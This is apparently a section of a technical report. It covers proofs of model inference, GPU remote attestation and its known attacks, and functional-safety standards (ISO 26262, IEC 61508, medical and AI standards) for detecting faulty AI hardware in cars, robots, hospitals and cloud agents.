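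A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proving 1% of all answers would increase an operator's computing by 41% to 50%, whereas rerunning 1% increases it by less than 1%. An operator who has the weights and only wants to find faulty chips should therefore rerun the model. Proofs make more sense for customers who can't get the weights, or for a few decisions that are worth the money.

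Both systems also prove the answer of an integer version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the bfloat16 original at only 86.3% of positions. The loss of ability seems smaller than that suggests, since integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and on school maths problems. Song correctly objects that an honest company running the ordinary model will sometimes be unable to prove its answer. The company can avoid this only by serving users the integer version.

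Song's method proves that randomly chosen parts of the ordinary calculation were done correctly, within a tolerance for rounding. With the default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. The method can therefore expose a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it offers little protection against a fault that changes one word.

Other methods that prove only samples have the same weakness. *Seal, Then Sample* divided one run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and proved five of them, so if a single part is wrong, the proof has only a 3% chance of covering it. The whole process took 13.9 hours, including 21 minutes for the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the proving time for Llama-2-7B from 388 seconds with zkLLM to a few milliseconds. It does this by revealing only the values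 along certain paths through the model, so an error elsewhere may go unnoticed.

Trusting a proof also requires trusting the program that checks it. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast checker on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code in use all match.

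## What attestation proves about a device

A customer who runs a model on a rented server can't see which chip does the work or what firmware it has loaded. With remote attestation, the device produces a signed report about its identity, firmware and settings, which another party checks before trusting the device. Attestation takes far less computation than running the model again or producing a cryptographic proof, but the report doesn't show whether the device computed its answers correctly.

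On GPUs, attestation is part of confidential computing, a protected mode that hides a customer's data and model from the company that runs the server. NVIDIA introduced this mode with the H100's generation. The GPU relies on a confidential virtual machine on the same server. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the server's own software can't read it. Intel's version of this virtual machine technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

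### From a key in the chip to the release of the weights

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how attestation works on an H100. NVIDIA publishes only outlines of the process, so the researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, intercepted the exchanges between the driver and the chip and compared them with NVIDIA's patents.

Attestation starts with a unique secret key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacture. NVIDIA also signs a certificate for the matching public key. Only a security processor inside the chip can use the secret key, so anyone with the public key can check that a signature came from that chip.

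When the GPU starts, a small program that nobody can change checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece checks the one after it. These checks block firmware that NVIDIA didn't sign, but they don't block an old version with a known flaw, because its signature is also valid. So the GPU also measures its firmware by calculating hashes of it. It mixes some of these hashes with its built-in secret to create a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports.

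A program called the verifier then checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a tampered driver can't substitute a false one. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the other certificates.

The verifier also supplies a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the GPU must include in the signed report. Without a nonce, a dishonest operator could save a good report, change the firmware, and then present the old report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a matching nonce among the results of a check, along with the driver and firmware versions.

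The report contains 64 measurements of firmware and settings. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of allowed values for that driver and firmware, then checks each measurement against it. A single mismatch means the GPU isn't in the expected state.

If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. A company that wants to keep its weights secret can encrypt them and have a separate server release the decryption key only after the check succeeds. NVIDIA describes this arrangement for encrypted software images and other secrets. The check has to come first because a failed report does little to protect weights that are already on the wrong machine.

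The CPU side needs its own report. Intel describes two independent verifiers, its own for the virtual machine and one run by NVIDIA for the GPU. Other parts of the server can also produce reports. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several network cards and a switch that connects GPUs.

### Adding the model's identity

The GPU's 64 measurements don't include the model. The virtual machine can supply this missing information, because the CPU's report has room for measurements made by the software inside it. On Intel's TDX, that software can hash the model file while loading it and add the result to a running value:

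new value = hash(old value followed by the file's hash)

Software can add to this value but can't set it to a chosen number or undo an earlier step. If a program loads the wrong model and records that model's hash, it can't later remove the record. The verifier repeats the calculation with the files it expects and compares the results. It takes the model's hash from the developer's signed release. Intel's and AMD's reports also have a free 64-byte field where software can put a hash directly.

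The customer relies on the loading program to hash the same model file that it sends to the GPU. The CPU therefore measures the virtual machine's initial contents at launch, and the customer checks that these include the right loading program before trusting the hash. If that program has a bug, the attestation report could still contain the correct hash of a model that the GPU never received.

### What a valid report leaves open

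| Question | Does a valid report answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA GPU? | Yes, if its keys are still secret |
| Does it run known firmware? | Yes |
| Is protected mode on? | Yes |
| Which model did the server load? | Only if trusted software measured it |
| Does the GPU calculate correctly? | No |
| Is the chip free of trojans? | No |
| Are the weights still intact an hour later? | No |

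A worn-out multiplier doesn't change the GPU's key or firmware, so ByteDance's defective GPUs could have passed attestation while making errors. A chip with a trojan in its official design would also leave the factory with a genuine key. Even software can pass attestation and still contain errors, because, as the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) states, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct."

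Like a signature on the model file, the measurement doesn't cover later changes in memory, so a new report made after a bit flip will contain the same hashes as before. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheating in computer games, also acknowledges this limit. To cover the weights, the software in the virtual machine would have to recalculate their checksum and include it in the new report.

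Protected mode makes deliberate changes harder. Normally, a server administrator can read and alter the GPU's memory and control registers. In protected mode, a firewall blocks access to nearly all the memory. When Gu and colleagues tried to read the whole register space of an H100 from outside, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values. NVIDIA hasn't published what most registers do.

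The firewall doesn't protect against accidental bit flips. The GPU has to hold the weights unencrypted to calculate with them, so detecting a flip there still depends on error-correcting memory and checksums.

Gu and colleagues also examined six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. Encryption protected most of the data, but some control information remained exposed, and a malicious host might be able to reorder or skip certain commands. They couldn't assess the security of the route that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed. An outsider can verify that a GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA released, but is much less able to verify that this firmware is secure.

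### The cost of protected mode

Estimates of the slowdown range from about 1% to 40%, depending mostly on the software. The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), and those for the newer B200 come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

| Hardware | Work | Effect of protected mode |
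|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Answering with Mistral-7B | First token 22% later, 15% fewer tokens per second |
| One H100 | Answering with Qwen3-30B-A3B | First token 28% later, 17% fewer tokens per second |
| B200s, well configured | Answering | About 1% to 3% slower |
| B200s, standard software | Answering | 30% to 40% slower |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% slower |

To make up for the lost speed, the H100's operator would need 17.7% more capacity for the first model and 21.1% more for the second. That study didn't look for the causes of the slowdown, so better settings might have reduced it.

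Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, traced the delay in protected mode to encrypting the commands sent to the GPU and the traffic between GPUs. The arithmetic was no slower. Each command took 15.7 microseconds to send instead of 3.45. In a test program that sent about 181 commands per token step, protected mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the commands into one, the step took only 4% longer.

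Encryption also limited copying from the CPU to about 10 GB per second for each GPU. At that rate, reloading 70 GB of weights after a failed checksum would take at least seven seconds. To prevent leaks, protected mode switches off NVIDIA's detailed profiling of GPU programs, which engineers might want when they suspect a faulty chip. Neither study measured how long attestation takes, but a server needs it only at start-up and at whatever intervals the customer chooses.

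### Physical access to the server

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory. CyberInsider reports that, with physical access, they extracted secret signing keys from servers that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that an attestation report with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

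The attack doesn't touch GPU memory, but NVIDIA's protected mode relies on the confidential virtual machine, so the researchers could also defeat GPU attestation, according to SecurityWeek. A customer could receive a valid report while an unprotected machine ran the work, and whoever controlled that machine could read the weights or change the answers. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

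*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrated another attack. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install a small device made from $159 of parts. On Intel's TDX, a virtual machine with a backdoor could then pass attestation as a trusted one. The attack also interfered with protected virtual machines on AMD servers, but the researchers forged attestation reports only on Intel servers.

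The underlying weakness is that memory encryption on these servers hides data but doesn't guarantee that it is current. Older Intel and AMD designs aren't necessarily safer. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) mentions a similar earlier attack on servers with DDR4 memory.

Intel and AMD both replied to TEE.fail that their designs don't promise protection against such attacks. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research didn't change its earlier statement that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider. NVIDIA designed its protected mode for attackers who may intercept traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but not for advanced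 physical attacks such as opening the chip's package.

These replies are consistent with the companies' technical documents, but customers often buy confidential computing to protect their data from the cloud provider, which usually owns the building as well as running the software. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design distrusts the provider as the operator of the software but trusts it as the keeper of the hardware. That distinction is reasonable if the customer fears a hacker or a careless administrator, but it gives little assurance to a customer who fears the provider itself or a government that can compel it.

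One proposed remedy is to add evidence about who looks after the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines the usual attestation report with one signed by the cloud provider, which shows that the virtual machine is running on hardware in the provider's data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds an endorsement in which an organisation confirms that it manages the machine. Both would help against an attacker who forges reports from a server at home, but they would not stop an insider at the data centre, so the operator still needs guards and access control.

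Some attacks on attestation don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind attestation on an older AMD platform using only software. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a customer's connection to a compromised machine after the customer had checked a legitimate one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of the seven tested ways of tying the attestation report to the connection prevented this. A customer therefore has to verify both that the report is genuine and that the weights are going to the machine it describes.

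### The manufacturer's keys and signatures

For an NVIDIA GPU, nearly every step of attestation depends on NVIDIA. The company certifies the device's key, signs the firmware, publishes the expected measurements and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. It also offers to verify the report and return a signed result. A customer can run the verifier on a separate computer instead, but the verifier still compares the report with the measurements NVIDIA publishes.

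This arrangement is sensible for detecting a counterfeit GPU or altered firmware, since NVIDIA knows best what it made, but it doesn't help a customer who suspects NVIDIA. If someone stole one GPU's key, NVIDIA could revoke that GPU's certificate. A thief with the root certificate's private key could create convincing identities for devices NVIDIA never built, and replacing the root would affect every customer.

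The signatures also have to be impossible to forge in practice. AMD's reports, for instance, use ECDSA P-384 signatures. If someone found a way to calculate the secret key from the public one, they could sign false reports without touching the chip.

This question became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

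The statement names no algorithms, so it doesn't show whether attestation is affected. Operators can still use the time to find out which signatures their devices rely on and whether the makers plan to replace those signatures. An update may not be enough for chips already in use, because their first key and the first program they run are fixed at manufacture.

Switching to a new signature method before the old one is broken protects new attestation reports, because a forged signature works only against someone who still accepts the old method. But switching doesn't protect encrypted weights that an attacker has already recorded on their way to a server. The attacker could decrypt them later if the method that protected the connection is broken.

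### Open roots of trust

Customers could rely less on a chipmaker's word if outsiders could inspect the part of the chip that signs the reports. Caliptra is an open design for this part that chipmakers can build into their own products. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced it in 2022, and NVIDIA joined later, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*. Under its specification from the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open chip designs, Caliptra stores measurements of the code and settings a chip starts with, and signs reports with keys derived from a secret unique to that chip.

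Caliptra 1.0 covered identity and measurement. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, describes the newer version as a complete root of trust with stronger key management. Version 2.1 also supports ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature methods, so a chipmaker that adopts it can replace older signatures.

Caliptra's openness has already helped researchers find flaws. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh showed in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* that the power consumption of its signature circuit could leak secret information. The CHIPS Alliance says version 2.1 includes countermeasures against such leaks.

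A correctly signed report can still be false, as a flaw disclosed in 2026 shows. Under certain conditions, an attacker could change Caliptra 2.1's firmware after the security check, and the chip would keep reporting the original firmware's hash. The attacker first had to compromise another controller on the chip, according to OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass*. A verifier would have seen the expected hash and accepted the device.

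As with any open design, the factory could still build something different. The CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to use the published code without changes, but its specification doesn't cover how they physically integrate it into each chip. Caliptra is also only a small part of an accelerator, so outsiders can inspect the circuits that sign the report but not the ones that multiply the weights.

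## Requirements for vehicles, medicine and other safety-critical uses

A genuine GPU with approved firmware can still compute wrongly, and in a car or a factory robot a wrong result can kill someone. Engineers who build such machines set a limit on how often the hardware may fail dangerously and design the system to stay within it. Most of this work follows either IEC 61508, a standard for industrial systems in general, or ISO 26262, which adapts its approach to road vehicles.

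### A budget for dangerous failures

Under ISO 26262, engineers start with a possible failure, such as the brakes not responding. They judge how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily a driver could still prevent an accident. These judgments determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, with D the strictest. Braking and steering typically need ASIL D, while object-recognition systems typically need ASIL B, as Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) explain in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*.

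ISO 26262 treats design mistakes and random hardware faults differently. Careful development can prevent design mistakes, such as designing a car with square wheels (Texas Instruments, 2020). Random faults are unavoidable because all electronics eventually fail, so the standard sets numerical targets for them.

| Level | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Single faults that are harmless or covered by a safety measure | Hidden faults that are harmless or come to light |
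|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | At most 100 | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| ASIL C | At most 100 | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| ASIL D | At most 10 | At least 99% | At least 90% |

A hidden fault does no harm until something else fails. For example, a backup computer may have stopped working months ago without anyone noticing. A fault that the system catches and handles in time doesn't count as a dangerous failure.

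Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU* gives the ASIL D target as below 10 failures per billion hours, but lists this figure as a "possible source" for a company's own target. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) describes the rate as an average over the system's lifetime. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, could average almost four such failures a year and still meet the target. ISO 26262, the standard that defines ASIL D, also lets engineers evaluate each cause of failure separately instead of calculating an overall rate.

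IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The limit on the failure rate falls from 10,000 failures per billion hours at SIL 1 to 10 at SIL 4, as *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) explains. Equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown system, has a limit per use instead of per hour. The strictest aviation level corresponds to one failure per billion hours, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020).

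These limits apply to the whole electronic system, so a single chip gets only part of the budget. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) divides the ASIL D budget by chip area, which leaves the small AI accelerator between 0.12 and 0.27 failures per billion hours, depending on its version. To estimate a chip's rate, engineers add up its parts:

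failure rate = sum over all parts of (size × share of faults that corrupt the result × raw fault rate)

Suppose a chip has 16 megabits of memory, each megabit has 50 faults per billion hours, and 5% of those faults corrupt the result. The memory alone then causes 16 × 50 × 0.05 = 40 corrupted results per billion hours, which is four times the ASIL D limit if all of them are dangerous. Error-correcting code (ECC) that repairs 99% of the faults would lower this to 0.4.

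A company can't confirm such low rates just by driving. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) reports more than 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is about 10 million hours, in which a system at the ASIL D limit would fail dangerously 0.1 times on average. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the limit would take about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers therefore calculate the rates, using failure data from reference works such as Siemens's SN 29500.

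### Field data against the target

The best field data on silent errors in GPUs come from ByteDance's training clusters, where Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents:

18 ÷ 35 million GPU-hours ≈ 510 per billion GPU-hours

This is roughly 50 times the ASIL D limit and five times the ASIL B limit. But the comparison is only a rough guide, partly because the chips and the work are different. ByteDance was training language models on data-centre GPUs, whereas a car runs trained models on a chip made for vehicles, amid vibration and large temperature changes, so its rate could be higher or lower.

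The count is also uncertain. The 18 incidents came from 13 GPUs, and counting each GPU once lowers the rate to about 370 per billion hours. The second half of the deployment had five incidents, a rate of about 290 if both halves had the same number of GPU-hours. But the sampled checks probably missed some incidents.

Many errors would also be harmless in a car. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) injected 2,400 random GPU faults into a driving system in simulation. About 1.9% of the faults changed the commands to the vehicle, and none led to a safety violation. One reason may be that the system received new sensor data 7.5 times a second, so a correct result could soon replace a wrong one. If only 1.9% of ByteDance's incidents had affected a car's commands, the rate of such incidents would be about 10 per billion hours. That is probably too optimistic, since a defective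 GPU can make the same error repeatedly, while each injected fault was a single event.

The ASIL D limit also applies only to failures that remain after all safety measures. If checks caught 99% of 510 incidents in time, about five would remain, which is within the limit. A GPU with ByteDance's incident rate would therefore be hard to justify as the only system steering a car, but it might be acceptable with good enough checks and a backup.

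### Backup computers and self-testing chips

Waymo's driverless cars have no human to take over, so they carry spare hardware. The company compares its computer to two independent engines that normally work as one unit, but if one has a fault, the other takes over. Waymo says on its website that a secondary computer is always running and can bring the car to a safe stop if the primary one fails. The cars also have backup steering, brakes and power supplies, and a separate collision-avoidance system that can brake if the main system doesn't respond.

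This arrangement helps when a computer crashes or loses power. It helps with silent errors only if the car detects them, and Waymo doesn't explain publicly how its computers would do that. Two computers that share the work don't necessarily calculate the same thing, so there may be no matching results to compare. The collision-avoidance system can still prevent some accidents, because it doesn't depend on detecting the main computer's error.

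Chips for cars usually get their safety rating in combination with other parts. NVIDIA reports that its DRIVE AGX Orin chip meets ASIL D for avoiding design mistakes but only ASIL B for handling random faults. Independent assessors found that the concept for the board and the complete system meets ASIL D. ISO 26262 allows this kind of increase through ASIL decomposition, which *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes as combining redundant and diverse parts with lower ratings to meet a stricter one.

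Decomposition works only if the parts fail independently. If two parts each had 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, the ASIL B limit, and a tenth of those failures had a common cause, the shared failures alone would reach the ASIL D limit of 10.

NVIDIA's Orin platform also includes an Infineon microcontroller that meets ASIL D, according to *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains*. Such a safety island is a small, very reliable processor beside the powerful one. It can watch for error signals, restart parts of the main chip and guide the car to a safe stop, but it's far too slow to repeat the large model's calculations. Processors for this role often run in lockstep. Andreasyan and colleagues mention one from Andes Technology, certified to ASIL D in 2025, that combines two lockstep cores with ECC.

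Industrial robots are getting similar chips. NVIDIA's IGX Thor has a safety island with its own power supply and clocks that is suitable for systems up to SIL 3, according to NVIDIA's introduction to Halos for Robotics. The chip can test its own logic and memory for hidden faults, and designers can pair different processing units, such as the GPU and the CPU, so that one checks the other. Pairing probably protects better against silent errors, because self-tests are likely to miss some faults that appear only with certain inputs, as the diagnostics at ByteDance did.

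### Medical devices

A chart by the electronics maker PR electronics shows IEC 60601 as the medical counterpart to these standards. It requires electrical medical equipment to stay safe after a single fault. For example, an infusion pump might stop and sound an alarm. The standard may not cover software that reads scans on an ordinary server, but the software's maker would still normally follow ISO 14971, the general standard for managing medical device risks.

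ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer of a medical device to identify the hazards, decide which risks are acceptable and show that the device stays within those limits. It doesn't set a maximum number of failures per hour, which makes sense because a wrong dose and a slightly blurred image cause very different harm. A hospital therefore can't assume that two products are equally protected against a faulty GPU, and should ask each maker how its product detects wrong results.

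### Standards for AI and for deliberate attacks

The failure budgets cover accidents, and separate rules deal with attacks. Faults that an attacker can cause at will have no natural failure rate, and a hardware trojan is inserted deliberately, so it is neither a random fault nor a design mistake.

| Document | Where it applies | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Random hardware faults and design mistakes |
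| IEC 61508 | Industrial systems | The same |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Systems that work as designed but perform badly, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Wrong or inadequate AI outputs, design mistakes and random hardware errors |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Road vehicles | Deliberate attacks |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturers | Managing the risk of attacks |
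| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | Deliberate attacks |

ISO/PAS 8800 is the most relevant of these to AI models in cars. ISO (2024) describes it as a way to build a convincing argument that the AI poses no unreasonable risk. It treats the trained model as a part of the vehicle that can fail, but its published scope doesn't mention attacks. It also leaves out how companies develop AI that runs outside the vehicle, such as in the cloud. ISO has already marked the document for revision. A technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers AI safety functions in other industries, and a further specification is in preparation.

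Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) forecasts a third edition of ISO 26262 in the second quarter of 2028 and lists AI validation among the gaps the committees still need to address.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers analyse who might attack the vehicle and how, then choose defences according to the risk. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing these risks, and countries that apply it can refuse to approve vehicles from a manufacturer without one. Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and fix security flaws.

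Some safety measures also work against attackers. Lockstep cores can catch a brief voltage fault that affects only one of them, and ECC repairs single bit flips whatever their cause. But a safety certificate doesn't show that a chip can withstand an attack. Two lockstep cores from the same factory could contain the same trojan. GPUThor produced triple bit flips, which ECC turned into wrong data. The risk of such flips would be negligible if flips happened only by accident.

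### Responding within the time available

When a system detects a fault, it has only a limited time before someone could get hurt. ISO 26262 calls this the fault tolerant time interval, and the design has to satisfy

time to detect the fault + time to reach safety ≤ fault tolerant time interval

A car travelling at 100 km/h with sensors that update 7.5 times a second covers almost 4 metres between updates. If it checked its model's weights only once a minute, it could travel 1.7 kilometres with a damaged model. The car therefore has to compare results continuously, and the backup has to be running already when the fault occurs.

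Switching off a faulty driving computer would be dangerous while the car is moving fast. A driver-assistance system can return control to the driver, who is supposed to be watching the road. More automated cars have to keep driving until they reach what engineers call a minimal-risk condition, such as being stopped at the side of the road. If two computers disagree and neither reports a fault, slowing down is often the safer choice, but braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there can also cause a crash. A third, simpler system is therefore useful for deciding which computer to follow.

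A warehouse robot can usually just stop, or it can fall back on a simpler system. NVIDIA gives the example of a forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own safety sensors would keep stopping it inside the narrow trailer, so it may ignore them once cameras in the building and an AI model have checked that nobody is nearby. If a camera fails or the AI's input looks unusual, the safety island turns the forklift's own safety functions back on, which slows the forklift but means its safety no longer depends on the AI.

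A hospital that uses AI to read scans usually has minutes or hours, which is enough time to repeat the analysis on another machine. If the results differ, the software should withhold both and send the scan to a radiologist. Showing the doctor a doubtful result with a small warning is riskier than withholding it, because a plausible mistake may influence the diagnosis. For a suspected stroke, where minutes count, the software should send the scan to the radiologist at once instead of waiting for a third run. The hospital also has to recheck the scans that the suspect machine has read since its last successful test.

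An AI agent in the cloud can often wait a second or more before it acts, which leaves time to check actions that may be hard to reverse, such as sending a payment or deleting a database. The server can hold the agent's proposed command, have a second GPU calculate it independently, and carry it out once if both agree. It has to compare the commands before executing either of them, or it could send the payment twice. If they disagree, the agent should stop and ask a person. The operator doesn't need to check every step this way, because some mistakes, such as an error in a draft email, are easy to correct.

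In all these systems, the suspect chip should stay out of service until someone has tested it. Restarting it isn't enough, as the rebooted GPU at ByteDance showed. In a data centre, another GPU can take over within minutes, but a car that has lost one of its two computers has no backup left. It should finish its trip safely and be taken to a workshop before it drives again.
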